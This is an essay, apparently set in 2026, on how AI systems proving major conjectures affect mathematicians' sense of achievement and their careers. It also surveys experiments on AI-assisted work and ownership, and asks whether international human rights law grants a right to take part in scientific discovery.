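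Álvaro Lozano-Robledo's essay answers a student who felt "lost in life completely" and asked whether universities would still have room for people with passion who weren't the brightest minds. He advises students to stay calm and keep studying, though he fears losing a generation of mathematicians. He thinks the gloomiest predictions come mostly from companies that want to impress investors and never say how much computing they wasted on failures. He was right that they were hiding many failures, since OpenAI's model had failed on about 90 per cent of the problems it tried. But six weeks after the essay, Alpöge announced his proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Lozano-Robledo had warned that his answers might "age like milk", and acknowledged that as a tenured professor he had less to fear than his students.

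At the Philadelphia congress in July, even mathematicians who thought AI might eventually surpass people at every mathematical task said mathematics would not then be "solved", because solving open problems is only one of its goals. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* reports that they expected AI to change which values people should pursue, but not why people might want to do mathematics. Jacob Tsimerman, who appeared with the prizewinners there, told students to keep learning because nobody knows how the world will turn out. He also told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that mathematicians had no consensus about what they wanted.

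### Why good problems can run out

Tao had been worrying that mathematics could run short of good problems, and explained why in posts on the day of the Navier–Stokes announcement. Anyone can make up as many problems as they like, but Tao (2026) thinks the vast majority would teach people nothing. They show no sign of connecting with other questions, or they are so easy or so hopeless that people learn nothing by trying. For example, nobody has worked out the digit of π at position 10^(10^10), and finding it would teach nobody anything. Tao compares the good problems to drinking water, which a country can run out of even though it is surrounded by an ocean.

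To find good problems, mathematicians need a sense of which questions lie just beyond the reach of known techniques. Tao argues that AI has destroyed this sense in many areas by flattening the differences in difficulty. He says nobody can see a clear line between the problems AI can solve and those it can't, because the technology changes too fast and companies don't publish their failures or explain how they found their solutions. So when a machine solves a problem without an explanation, people lose that problem and get little help in finding the next one. Tao therefore describes companies as mining good problems in a non-renewable way.

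Spotting a promising problem has therefore become the scarce part of research. Even a rumour that somebody is working on one can lead others to use a huge amount of AI on it, and they may solve it before the original project reaches its full potential. Tao fears that researchers will stop sharing their best ideas in response, which would reverse centuries of open science.

He also says that problems too hard for AI certainly still exist, because there is no limit to how difficult a problem can be, and some are undecidable, meaning that no proof from the accepted axioms can settle them. But this supply of problems doesn't help our mathematician much, because she probably can't solve a problem that no machine can solve, and she can't tell in advance which problems those are.

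How bad the shortage of good problems gets depends partly on how quickly people can understand the machines' results. Aaronson has no doubt that mathematicians who understood the new ideas in the October papers could use them to do all sorts of new things, so a solved problem can still lead to others if somebody explains the solution. Tao has proposed an "analysis-required" label for some problems. His claim that machines are using up good problems faster than people can find new ones is more modest, and easier to believe, than Bostrom's suggestion that important discoveries might run out for good. However, nobody has measured how fast good problems are being used up or found.

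Mathematicians can also spoil a problem for one another without AI. David Bessis, who left academic mathematics and founded a machine-learning company, announced what he considers his best theorem in a remark at the bottom of the last slide of his last invited talk. He never wrote out the proof, hoping that some bright young mathematician would. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) admits that by claiming the result he had removed anyone else's incentive to do so.

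### Theorems and understanding

Bessis thinks mathematicians give credit for the wrong things. His second-best theorem was easy to prove once he had the right definitions. The hard part was sensing that such a theorem ought to exist and finding a framework that made it easy to express. But in the profession's honour code, as he satirises it, definitions score zero, explaining other people's work scores less than zero, and the best jobs go to whoever proved the hardest theorems. Bessis calls the theorems and proofs "official math", and the intuitions and mental techniques behind them "secret math". Outsiders have only seen official math, and he now thinks their misunderstanding of the subject threatens its existence.

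Bessis takes his motto from William Thurston, who held that mathematicians produce human understanding. Collas and Avigad also quote Thurston, who won the Fields Medal in 1982. In 1994, Thurston argued that a proposal to divide mathematical work into speculating and proving would perpetuate the myth that mathematical progress is measured in theorems. He compared the myth to the mistake of someone who prints out the first 10,000 primes. Avigad (2026) opens *Mathematical Understanding* with another passage, in which Thurston denies that mathematicians are trying to meet an "abstract production quota" and measures their success by whether they help people think more clearly.

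Collas adds an economic argument. Any trained mathematician can reproduce a proof, but each reader has to rebuild the understanding for herself, with help from books, seminars and teachers. Funders pay for papers and universities sell courses, but nobody pays directly for understanding. This mattered less when the people who proved theorems usually understood them too. Now that machines can prove theorems very cheaply, a funder who wanted only theorems has little reason to keep paying people who understand them.

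As evidence that understanding is hard to mass-produce, Collas mentions reports that AI companies got disappointing results from training on published papers and online forums and had to pay mathematicians to write new explanations. This shows that the companies valued human explanations, but not that models will always need them. AI can also help people understand mathematics. Matt Baker, in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026), says he has used it to better understand mathematical ideas that interest him.

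In June a working group that had formed after a conference at Leiden University published similar concerns in the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026). The International Mathematical Union endorsed it, and more than 2,600 people have signed it. It lists five values that AI threatens: proofs that are certain and impart "understanding of why their conclusions are true"; results that are "attributable to specific authors"; arguments that are "transparent and subject to independent verification"; mathematicians' judgment of one another's work by its "depth, difficulty, and significance"; and the "autonomous shaping of the direction of research".

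The group was writing about the technology of May 2026. Its first worry, that machines would produce plausible but wrong proofs, already looks partly dated because Lean can now check very long proofs. As the group also noted, people still have to make sure that the formal statement in Lean means what mathematicians intended. The other worries remain more relevant, since a computer's check of 17 million lines has not helped anyone understand the Riemann hypothesis any better.

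The declaration doesn't list finding proofs as a value in its own right. It treats discovery mainly as something people get credit for, and difficulty as a standard for judging their work. Of the values it lists, autonomy comes closest, since the group feared that researchers would choose questions because machines could handle them rather than because the questions were important. A world in which machines found every proof, explained it beautifully and cited every source would satisfy most of the declaration, even though our mathematician would still have lost her problem.

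### Borretti's world without human understanding

Even on Thurston's view, the profession can survive only if somebody is willing to pay for human understanding, and Borretti thinks nobody will need it. He expects some AI systems to do the mathematics, others to use it in science, and still others to use the science in engineering. A firm that employed people to understand each result would lose out to firms that didn't. Borretti predicts a "demon-haunted world" full of marvellous devices whose workings no human understands. He doesn't think this is inevitable, because people can choose not to make themselves obsolete.

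This is a strong argument about what firms will pay for, because a company that wants a better battery has little reason to care whether any human understands the mathematics behind it. It is a weaker argument about what people need. For Heidari and Mohseni, understanding includes being able to challenge a result without depending on a particular AI system. If nobody could follow any of the reasoning behind a device, people would have to rely on machines to tell them whether it was safe.

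Buckmaster defends understanding without appealing to need. On 21 October he asked readers to suppose that a machine certified a proof of the Riemann hypothesis "tomorrow", and said that mathematicians would still want to know why it was true. A machine's proof arrived 30 days later, and the question of why the hypothesis is true is still unanswered. Buckmaster thinks a bare certificate would be about as satisfying as the answer in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, where a computer spends 7.5 million years on the meaning of life and announces that the answer is 42.

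Borretti and Buckmaster could both be right, since people often want things that no employer needs. Mathematics would then survive as something people study because they want to understand it, but it would support far fewer careers. Ranade has heard people say that mathematics will become more like the humanities, and asks how many students will choose it if it no longer leads to a good job and a steady life.

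### Credit, jobs, secrecy and the problems themselves

Many of the complaints mathematicians made about AI companies in 2026 concerned credit, secrecy and fair dealing. In the collection from Proofs and Prompts, Henry Wilton objects that OpenAI refuses to say who wrote its papers, doesn't submit them to journals, and hasn't shared basic information about how it chose the problems or how often it failed. Buckmaster accuses AI companies of "strip mining" data that includes unpublished work, private notes and grant applications, and then competing with their own customers using models that the public can't get. A company could answer all of these complaints by naming its authors, citing its sources, paying for its data, publishing its failures and giving mathematicians the same models it used, but it would still have solved their problems before they could.

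Mathematicians' complaints about jobs are partly about university decisions. On 2 August, a day after the ten results, Tasmin Chu, a doctoral student at the California Institute of Technology, called language models an existential threat to the mathematical community. Coda Story, which quotes Chu's essay, notes that mathematicians share many of their worries with everyone else, including the fear that there will be no jobs when they graduate. Some jobs and training places were disappearing for reasons other than AI. The mathematician Michael Harris wrote in Boston Review in June that the United States had lost 200 mathematics PhDs this year because of cuts to graduate programmes.

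Training is harder to separate from achievement. The mathematician Henry Bradford worries that bright young people will lose their reason to put in the years of effort needed to contribute anything. Someone who never acquires the skill can't have the achievement either, even if she would have been happy to prove things a machine had already proved.

Other complaints are about the loss of discovery. Nicholas Williams, for example, is sad for people who like solving problems. Hampshire describes creating new mathematics as one way people have encountered the divine. Learning an old theory can do this too, because the learner follows reasoning that another human has worked through, but no human has worked through Alpöge's 17 million lines.

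Mathematicians can still contribute in some ways, though. Roman Sauer, another mathematician in the Proofs and Prompts collection, has a favourite trick that replaces one kind of geometric object with another from a different field. The trick and two papers that used it appeared in OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems. Sauer was stunned, and concluded that mathematicians must "radically expand" their view of what they do. If the model would have failed without his idea, he contributed to both results in Dietz's sense, but he achieved neither, because he didn't know that anyone was trying to prove them.

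The loss of priority might matter less to future mathematicians. *Mathematics of the Future* (Etingof and Gerovitch, 2026) proposes that the profession replace an "ownership culture" built on priority and publication records with one that values understanding, judgement and communication. It also proposes that universities rely more on talks, discussions and oral exams when hiring. These changes might help people who start their careers under them, but they would do less for someone who has already spent ten years trying to be first.

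None of this shows that solving a problem first wrongs the people who were working on it. Mathematicians have always done this to one another, and Ruth didn't wrong Clara by publishing in March. Aaronson thinks open problems are there for anyone to try. He also argues that asking companies to leave them alone would protect mathematicians' careers without benefiting the public, and that nobody could enforce it once anyone with a subscription has the same tools. He is right that a ban wouldn't work, but people can have duties that nobody can enforce. His argument about the public is better, although he has also asked whether the solutions are worth it.

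The best argument that someone has been wronged starts from the idea, shared by Wilton and Tao, that good problems are a common resource. A fleet that empties a bay may wrong the villagers who live off it, even if no single catch does. But the fleet takes the fish away, while a company that publishes a proof gives everyone the answer, so the complaint is strongest when people can learn almost nothing from the proof. Even then, the villagers would need some rule or understanding about how much each boat may take, and mathematicians in 2026 had only a request from the advisory group.

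The Navier–Stokes dispute helps to distinguish solving a problem first from misconduct by a company. Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Alpöge, and OpenAI denies having seen that work. If a company did use a customer's private drafts, it would wrong him just as a referee would by stealing an idea from a paper under review. The wrong would be the theft, whether or not the company solved the problem first.

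Racing someone to a result after hearing a rumour is harder to judge. If a famous professor heard that a student was close to solving a problem and put a large team on it, the professor would be behaving badly, and might even wrong the student if professors owe students some protection. It isn't clear that an AI company owes similar protection to a mathematician it has never dealt with.

When Alpöge announced his proof, another mathematician, Alessandro Maria Masullo, was working on a different approach to the Riemann hypothesis. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Masullo has a 940-page manuscript, which he says is far from ready and has several problems. Masullo has lost the chance to be first, though nobody wronged him, since Alpöge had no duty to wait. But people can read 940 pages, and if Masullo repairs the argument, he could still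 give mathematicians the first proof of the Riemann hypothesis that any of them understands.

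## Experiments on people who make and solve things with AI

The mathematicians who wrote about their losses in 2026 were experts, and each chose what to say. Psychologists have studied a narrower question with ordinary people. They have some people do a task with AI and others do it alone, then compare how the two groups feel. These experiments bear on an argument that John Danaher, who recommended a life of games, made with the philosopher Sven Nyholm.

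### The achievement gap

Danaher and Nyholm argue that automation creates "achievement gaps" at work, where the work still gets done but the worker's part is too small or too easy to be much of an achievement. They think an achievement is greater when the result is more valuable, when it came from the person's own activity rather than luck, when it required more effort, time or stress, and when the person did it willingly. Machines tend to weaken all of these except willingness. They take over the most valuable tasks, save people effort and make the result depend less on what the worker does. A warehouse worker who follows a route planned by an algorithm may finish the day exhausted, but she doesn't do the part of the job that takes foresight.

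*Workplace automation without achievement gaps* argues in reply that this claim rests on several conceptual ambiguities, and that the general threat of automation to meaningful work is more worrying. Scripter (2024), in *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, identifies one ambiguity. The thesis could mean that automation may create achievement gaps, or, more strongly, that people may lose opportunities for achievement on balance. A translator who now only corrects machine drafts has a gap where her translating used to be, but she may achieve more than before if she spends the time she saves on writing a novel.

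To support the weak reading, researchers would have to randomly assign people to work with or without AI and show that those with AI contributed less of their own skill and effort to equally good results. The strong reading needs much more evidence, because researchers would have to follow the same people for years to see how they spent their time. Most experiments so far last an hour or two and ask people how they feel. The answers can show whether people notice that they contribute less and whether they mind, but not how much they achieved.

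### Going back to working alone

*AI can immediately boost worker productivity* (Braun, 2025) describes four experiments that Suqing Wu, Yukun Liu and colleagues ran with about 3,500 people. Participants did ordinary office tasks, such as writing a Facebook post, an email or a performance review. Some used ChatGPT for one task and then did another without it, while the rest did both alone. After using ChatGPT, people's intrinsic motivation, meaning their interest in a task for its own sake, was 11 per cent lower, and they were 20 per cent more bored. The researchers attribute this to people feeling less connected to work they weren't fully in charge of.

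A simpler explanation for some of this is that writing an email is duller when you have just watched a machine write one in seconds. Penn State's *Passive AI use at work increases feelings of work meaninglessness, study finds* describes a later experiment that makes this look plausible. About 270 professionals wrote something typical of their jobs. One group worked alone, another developed their own ideas with AI, and a third copied and pasted what the AI produced. Then everyone did a second task alone.

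Those who copied and pasted felt nearly 20 per cent less ownership of the result than those who wrote alone. They also found the work nearly 10 per cent less meaningful and were nearly 10 per cent less confident that they could do it themselves. But they enjoyed the task more and were more satisfied with the outcome, by up to 29 per cent. Once they had to write for themselves, their satisfaction fell to 21 per cent below that of people who had always written alone, and their confidence and sense of meaning stayed low.

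The copiers were happiest with the task they did the least work on. A hedonist could say that the AI benefited them until the researchers took it away, whereas Danaher and Nyholm would say that they achieved almost nothing. The experiment can't settle that disagreement, but it shows why satisfaction is a poor measure of achievement. Yidan Yin, one of the researchers, thinks the copiers also felt unneeded after seeing a machine do their job well. Scott Aaronson described the same loss in mathematics, and it can apparently begin in a session of 20 to 30 minutes.

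People who worked on their own ideas with the AI did not differ meaningfully from those who wrote alone, which suggests that the harm comes from handing the task over. *Beyond Performance*, a conference poster by Lopez-Rodriguez, Alakbarli and colleagues (2026), also found that using AI reduced the sense of meaning and ownership among 408 participants, but less among those already satisfied with their jobs.

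### Who had the idea

The best evidence on which part of the work people need to do themselves comes from *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* (Hosanagar and Ahn, 2026), which reports an experiment in which 285 students each wrote a 1,000-word story alone in a 105-minute session. The next day they each wrote another with ChatGPT, in one of three randomly assigned ways. Some let the AI come up with, outline, draft and edit the story, and could only accept or reject the results. Others came up with the idea and outline themselves and left the drafting and editing to the AI. The rest worked with the AI throughout.

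Students who only approved the AI's work wrote in their reflections of feeling "super removed from the content of the story". They less often expressed pride in what they had made, though this difference just missed the stricter threshold for statistical significance that applies when researchers test ten themes at once. From the first day to the second, the change in raters' scores for the overall quality of their stories was 0.43 points lower, on a seven-point scale, than for students who worked with the AI throughout. Students who supplied only the idea and the outline seemed about as proud as those who worked with the AI throughout.

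The evidence on satisfaction is weaker than the essays suggest. Students who only approved the work were less satisfied on the second day than the other two groups, but when Hosanagar and Ahn compared how each student's ratings had changed since the first day, the differences between the groups could have been due to chance.

These three arrangements resemble some of the ways a mathematician might get a proof with an AI. Approving its work is like watching it find the proof, and working with it throughout is like taking hints. Sukaina Hirji's account of achievement implies that it matters a great deal who had the new idea, and the students' pride fits that fairly well. *Where Do I 'Add the Egg'?* (2025) describes earlier research in which academic writers cared about ideas and content, while creative writers cared about form and language. A mathematician might therefore be happy to let a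 machine write up her proof but miserable if it supplied the central idea.

Smaller contributions from AI can also reduce people's sense of ownership. In *Supporting Without Taking Over* (2026), people wrote about things they were grateful for. They found an AI that wrote alongside them easier to use than one that only gave them a structure, but those who accepted more of its suggestions felt less ownership and control. This is only a correlation, and people who cared less about the exercise may have accepted more suggestions. In *Optimized but Unowned* (2026), people felt less ownership of their personal goals, and less commitment to them, when an AI wrote the goals for them. The loss of ownership was about 55 per cent larger among people with little general confidence in their abilities, who are also the most likely to ask for such help.

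### People who were glad of the help

Other results go the opposite way. Zhi, Long and colleagues (2026), in *What Does AI Do for Cultural Interpretation?*, asked 400 Americans to interpret three poems. Some worked alone, some saw one AI interpretation, and some could read up to three. Expert graders scored the participants' interpretations from 1 to 5. Seeing one AI interpretation raised the scores by about 0.87 points. It also made people more confident and increased their enjoyment of the poems, with the odds of a higher enjoyment rating about 2.6 times those of people working alone. Access to up to three interpretations also raised the scores, but did not increase enjoyment or confidence.

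Only readers who had never taken a college humanities course got the extra pleasure. More experienced readers enjoyed the poems no more with AI than without, and those offered three interpretations were less confident than those offered none. Similarly, *Made in the Image of the Creator?* (Carson, Hanel and Van Tilburg, 2026) cites research on AI-assisted music in which experts lost more of their sense of ownership and control than novices did. If this pattern is general, experiments on students and online volunteers will understate what mathematicians stand to lose. An amateur can welcome a good interpretation of a poem, but an expert may feel replaced by it.

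About half of the participants who were shown an AI interpretation said they hadn't used it. One explained that the AI felt like "a threat that I had to do better than", and that they could be certain its other answers hadn't influenced them because they hadn't read them. Suits's William Seeker follows the same rule when he refuses to ask the machines. The participants whose answers overlapped most with the AI's scored higher on the graders' rubric and enjoyed the task less. Some of the credit for their scores belonged to the AI, which is a small example of an achievement gap. But since participants chose how much to copy, those who disliked the task may have copied more.

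In education, the evidence is often favourable. *Generative AI an academic equalizer?* cites reviews and experiments in which AI-assisted teaching increased students' motivation. These studies don't contradict Wu's, because students taught by AI still solve the problems themselves, while an AI that writes someone's email does the whole task for them.

People can also feel that something is theirs when they couldn't have made it alone. In *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026), respondents described one task with AI that felt like their own work and one that didn't. Only 42 per cent were definitely sure they could have done the first without AI, compared with 63 per cent for the second. Some of the projects people felt most attached to would have been impossible for them without AI. Respondents said the difference was who led the process and made the decisions. This supports Scripter's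 doubts about the strong reading, since AI may open some achievements to people while closing others. It doesn't show that every project was an achievement, though. Someone can be very attached to an app she directed an AI to build and have little idea how it works, and Bradford's requirement of competence would then count against calling the app her achievement.

### When the machine has already had a go

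In all these experiments, people used the AI or could see what it had written for them. A superintelligence would also affect people who never used it. Brookings' *When people think AI did the creative work* describes an experiment by Nikolova and colleagues that comes closer to their situation.

Researchers asked 1,511 people in the United States and 2,117 in the Netherlands to help with a campaign to get people to drink more water. Participants rated how meaningful the task was and then read the same three slogans. The researchers told a randomly chosen half that a marketing professional had written the slogans, and the other half that AI marketing software had. Participants then rated the task's meaning again and could propose a slogan of their own.

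Participants who thought an AI had written the slogans found the task less meaningful, but only by 0.07 standard deviations, far too little to notice in any one person. The effect on their behaviour was larger, as they were 3.4 percentage points less likely to offer a slogan, when only about 26 per cent of all participants offered one. This belief alone therefore put off roughly one in eight of the people who would otherwise have contributed.

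The comparison group believed that a human professional had gone first, so the experiment separates the effect of coming second to a machine from that of coming second to a person. Coming second to a machine seems to discourage people slightly more. But nobody in the experiment had spent years wanting to write slogans, and the participants who thought an AI had written the earlier slogans rated them as less creative and less persuasive. The experiment doesn't show how people would react to a machine whose slogans were obviously better than any they could write.

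### Having art and making it

Those lower ratings for identical slogans fit a wider pattern. Carson and colleagues review research showing that people are generally bad at telling AI-made art and writing from human work, but like a piece less once they suspect or learn that an AI made it. This effect is strongest among people who believe creativity is uniquely human. Some researchers attribute the effect to moral disgust or a feeling that the work is inauthentic.

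Perceived effort could also contribute to people's dislike of AI art, since they may admire a painting more if they think it took months. Psychologists call this the effort heuristic. In 2015, Christoph Fuchs and colleagues found that buyers were more attracted to handmade goods than machine-made ones, partly because they believed handmade things contained the maker's love. This belief helped explain the preference even after the researchers accounted for perceived effort, quality, uniqueness and price. Effort therefore probably explains some of the dislike of AI art, but is unlikely to explain all of it.

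A person may want a painting partly as a record of what somebody saw and did. A label saying who made it then gives her information she needs, so her preference for human work isn't necessarily prejudice, even though the painting looks the same either way. The same preference is much less reassuring for mathematicians. Carson and colleagues cite a finding that people favour human work most strongly when a product is symbolic, for example when it expresses something about its owner. A theorem doesn't express anything about the engineer who uses it, so she has no reason to pay more for a proof that a person found.

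Studies of buyers and audiences measure the value of having art, whereas the achievement gap concerns the value of making it. A woman who paints a poor watercolour that nobody wants to buy may still have spent the afternoon well. If machines painted better watercolours for free, collectors would gain and she would lose nothing, because she had no buyers. For a professional painter, selling and painting are harder to separate, because sales pay for the time to paint.

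In two of three studies by Carson and colleagues, 201 Americans and 250 Britons each recalled one creative work they had made alone and one they had made with AI. They rated how authentic, or like themselves, they had felt on a seven-point scale. The British group's average was 6.2 for the work made alone and 5.0 for the AI-assisted work, and the Americans' answers were very similar. Participants also reported less pleasure and more guilt and shame about the AI-assisted work, although average guilt and shame were low even then. The researchers did not assign anyone to use AI, and people may turn to it for the projects they care least about, so some of the gap could have existed without AI.

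### What effort is worth

Yudkowsky's suggestion that people overvalue whatever takes them effort has a long history in psychology. Elliot Aronson and Judson Mills studied the idea in 1959 using harsh initiations, and researchers now call it effort justification. In 2012, Michael Norton, Daniel Mochon and Dan Ariely gave it its best-known name, the IKEA effect, which describes how people value things more highly if they helped to make them. *Vibe Interventions* (2026) mentions a similar "I designed it myself" effect, which depends partly on people's sense of accomplishment and influence over the outcome.

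Carson and colleagues tested with their British group whether people preferred their unaided work only because it took more effort, as effort justification would suggest. After allowing for the effort each work took, the researchers found that people still felt more authentic and happier about the work they had made alone, but the differences in motivation and perceived quality disappeared. People may therefore have been less motivated with AI because there was less to do, which is close to Bradford's view that the effort itself matters. But causation could also run the other way, since people put more effort into projects that already interest them.

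The psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi described creative work as an end in itself, and many people who garden, run or do crosswords seek out effort they could avoid. But people are also glad to be spared effort, as the professionals who copied and pasted were. They were doing the kind of writing they do at work, on a task a researcher had chosen. People seem more likely to find effort rewarding in itself when they have chosen what to work on, as the mathematician did when she picked her conjecture ten years ago.

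None of these studies involved anything like her ten years, and none set a mathematics problem. The AI systems were also weak by the standards of late 2026. The story-writers used ChatGPT 3.5, and the poetry readers saw interpretations by GPT-4o. Hosanagar and Ahn expect better models to change the stories' quality more than the writers' feelings, because they think the wish to exercise judgement and control is a lasting part of human psychology. They seem right about the wish, but a writer can control a weak model partly because she can see where it goes wrong. She may find it much harder to insist on her own idea when the machine's is nearly always better.

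Even a large and lasting loss of pride would not show that anyone had wronged the students who only approved the AI's stories. They had agreed to take part, and they received the same course credit as everyone else.

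## Is there a right to take part in science?

The students in that experiment had agreed to take part, and afterwards they could go back to writing their own stories. Machines may make all the discoveries that people hoped to make, without anyone asking those people to agree. That would wrong them only if they had some claim to make discoveries themselves. International human rights law is a good place to look for such a claim, because it has recognised a right to share in science since 1948.

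### Receiving the benefits and doing the research

Article 27 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights gives everyone the right to take part in cultural life and "to share in scientific advancement and its benefits". The Declaration isn't a treaty, and the binding version of this right is Article 15 of the United Nations' *International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights* (1966), in force since 1976. States that ratify the Covenant recognise everyone's right to take part in cultural life and "to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress and its applications", and undertake to respect the freedom that research needs. The word "share" is missing from the treaty (both articles are reprinted in Porsdam and Porsdam Mann, *The Right to Science*).

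People can enjoy a benefit without helping to produce it, so the treaty might seem to give them a right to vaccines but not to research. The delegates who drafted the Declaration had argued about this. *The Dawning of a Right* (2021), a chapter in the same book, recounts that the first draft covered only the benefits of science, but China's delegate, Peng Chun Chang, persuaded the others to include scientific advancement. Cuba's delegate objected that "not everyone was sufficiently gifted to play a part". René Cassin, the French jurist who had reworked the first draft, agreed that people couldn't all play an equal part, but said that they could all share in the benefits. The delegates kept both ideas. The chapter argues that "share" in the Declaration means active participation, because the French and Spanish texts, which are equally valid, use *participer* and *participar*.

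They also disagreed about whether the right concerned scientists' freedom or the purposes of science, which the Soviet Union wanted to direct towards progressive aims (Schabas, 2023, *Codifying the human right to science*). In 1948 nobody had a reason to ask whether people would be the ones doing the science.

The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, which monitors the treaty, has since taken the broad view. Its *General comment No. 25* (2020) distinguishes "doing science" from the results, and rejects a rigid division between scientists who produce knowledge and a public that only receives the benefits. The committee reasons that science is part of cultural life, so the right to take part in cultural life includes a right to take part in scientific progress and in decisions about its direction. It says states should actively help ordinary people to do science and protect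 researchers' freedom to choose their own aims and methods.

The committee's comment is not binding, as Mazibrada, Plozza and Porsdam Mann note in *Innovating in uncharted terrain*. Plozza writes in *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) that the right rarely comes up in litigation, so a mathematician who relied on it in court would find few earlier cases to cite. The mathematician might also have to argue that mathematics is science, because the committee counts knowledge as science only if it can be tested and could turn out false, which fits a theory of the planets better than a theorem. But she could probably appeal to the right to take part in cultural life, which covers much more than science.

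### What UN bodies have written about AI

In 2020 the committee worried mainly that AI would put people out of work and reinforce discrimination. According to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights*, the High Commissioner published a report on AI in June 2026 that covers surveillance, discrimination and automated decisions, and in it asked states to assess the risks to human rights throughout an AI system's life. A UN expert body has also been working on AI and cultural rights. Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *Expert Panelist for UN Study on AI* mentions a panel in New York that discussed the body's draft study in April 2026.

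Alexandra Xanthaki, the UN's independent expert on cultural rights, has come closest to addressing the question of discovery. In *Artificial intelligence and creativity*, Xanthaki (2025) told the General Assembly that everyone has a right to be creative in all fields, including scientific enquiry. She therefore argued that AI tools must leave people the spaces they need for creativity, and that developers must design tools for serving creativity, "not replacing it". She reasons that people value creative work for its process as well as its outcome, and she lists a scientific discovery as one such outcome.

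Part of her case depends on the claim that machines can't really create anything and only imitate what people have already done. That claim is harder to defend now, given Moshkovitz's verdict on the Unique Games proof. But the point about process still holds, because someone can have good reason to make discoveries herself even if a machine's are more original.

It is harder to know how much space for creativity people need. A university that teaches students to prove theorems by hand leaves them some. A ban on using AI to prove a famous conjecture would too, but it would place a far greater burden on everyone else.

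### A right that machines could fulfil

Suppose a superintelligence publishes a free, clearly explained answer to every scientific question anyone can think of. The right to the benefits of science would then be better protected than ever. The committee also says that states should ensure that science progresses and that its results reach everyone, and the machine would be doing both.

People would still have every freedom they need for research. Schools would teach science to anyone, no government would censor it, and our mathematician could set up an institute and choose her own problems. She would still have the right to take part in scientific progress, but there would be hardly anything new left for her to discover.

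The right to take part in science would still have some content. The committee counts the "critical mind and faculties associated with doing science" among the benefits of science, and a student who rediscovers a law by experiment develops these just as much as its discoverer did. Citizens could also help to decide what the machine should be used for. In *A Day Late and a Dollar Short*, Hubert (2026) argues that this part of the right is already under threat, because AI companies have treated the public as recipients of AI's benefits and risks rather than letting them help to define those benefits and risks. She argues that states must inform the public and ask for its views before such a technology is widely deployed. That is a good argument for giving people a say in whether machines should solve everything, but people might well choose to let them.

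A lawyer could find a little more help in the committee's definition of science, which comes from UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture. It describes science as an enterprise in which "humankind" makes an organised attempt to discover how things work. Taken literally, this means that research with no people in it isn't science, so a state couldn't fulfil its duty to develop science by leaving everything to machines. But the definition dates from 2017, when people did all the research, and relying heavily on one word would be risky.

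The committee's rule against backsliding is more useful. It sets a strong presumption against removing programmes that the development of science needs. A government that closed its mathematics departments because machines prove theorems more cheaply would have to show that the closures were necessary and proportionate. The rule would protect people's chance to study and do mathematics, but it wouldn't stop anyone from solving a particular problem first.

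The law could even count against someone who wanted a problem left alone. A scientist who uses AI to work on a conjecture is exercising her freedom of research, and the committee says that states must meet a strict burden of justification if they limit the content of research.

### From an interest to a duty

A moral claim can exist before any law recognises it, as the claims of enslaved people did. The moral argument that people have a claim to discovery goes roughly like this:

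1. People have a weighty interest in real achievement.
2. Weighty interests put other people under duties to protect them.
3. Machines that solve everything take away people's chance of real achievement.
4. So anyone who has machines solve everything breaches a duty to the people who lose that chance.

John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971) offers a way to defend the claim about people's interests without assuming that scholarship is a higher calling. Rawls thinks people generally enjoy exercising their abilities, and enjoy it more as the abilities become more developed or complex. Someone who can play both chess and draughts will usually prefer chess. He also thinks self-respect may be the most important of the goods that everyone has reason to want. It includes a person's conviction that her plans are worth carrying out and her confidence that she can carry them out. A mathematician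 who feels that a machine has made her pointless may lose that conviction even if she is still confident in her abilities.

But Rawls doesn't think self-respect requires being the best at something or being needed for it. A person usually needs at least one group of people who share her interests and value what she does. Friends who meet every week to work through old theorems could give her that, even if machines had proved all of them.

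Rawls also imagines a brilliant man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass in parks, and who supports himself by solving difficult mathematical problems. Rawls concludes that counting grass is good for this man. A superintelligence would put him out of work but leave him everything he cares about. How much a person loses when machines take over mathematics depends on what place mathematics had in her life.

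An important interest does not always create a duty. Being loved matters more to most people than proving theorems, but nobody has a duty to fall in love with a lonely stranger. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the philosopher Joseph Raz says that a person has a right only if her interest is a sufficient reason for someone else to have a duty. Whether it is sufficient depends partly on how much the duty would burden other people. Letting the mathematician work undisturbed burdens them very little, but a duty to leave her problem unsolved would restrict everyone else who might want to solve it or needs the answer.

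Whether machines take away people's chance of achievement depends on what "achievement" means. If it means bringing something about through one's own skill and effort, as Bradford and Hirji hold, people can still achieve a great deal after machines have published the answers. Knowing that the answers exist may discourage them, but it doesn't make the work impossible. If achievement means discovering something nobody knew, or giving the world something it would otherwise have lacked, machines could take that chance away.

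The argument must use one meaning throughout. If it uses the broad one, the interest is weighty, but machines don't destroy the chance of satisfying it. They do destroy the chance of satisfying the narrow interest in making new discoveries, but far fewer people have it. Most people have never made a new scientific discovery or expected to, and few would say that anyone wronged them as a result. A defender could reply that making discoveries matters enormously to people who have built their lives around it. That is true of our mathematician after her ten years, and it is a good reason to treat her considerately, but it doesn't yet show that other people must leave the conjecture to her.

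### An adequate range of options

Raz's account of autonomy may offer a better route, because it concerns the options people have and not whether they succeed. He thinks an autonomous person makes her own life through her choices, which requires an adequate range of options. As an example of an inadequate range, he imagines a man who has fallen into a pit and can't climb out, but has enough food to survive. The man can decide when to eat, when to sleep and whether to scratch his left ear, but he has no choice about anything that matters.

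For Raz, an adequate range of options must be varied and worth having, and must include choices that shape a whole life as well as trivial ones. It doesn't have to include any particular option. Nobody today can discover an unmapped continent, and this doesn't make anyone less autonomous than the sailors who could. By the same reasoning, if machines made all the discoveries, people who could still raise children, make music, argue about politics and study the machines' proofs would seem to have plenty of good options.

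The argument gets stronger if more of those options disappear. In Bostrom's post-instrumental world, people would lose scientific discovery along with medicine, engineering and almost every other way of being useful. Raz's standard might then give a reason for concern, but the concern would be about everything people had lost, and leaving them a few theorems to prove would do little to address it.

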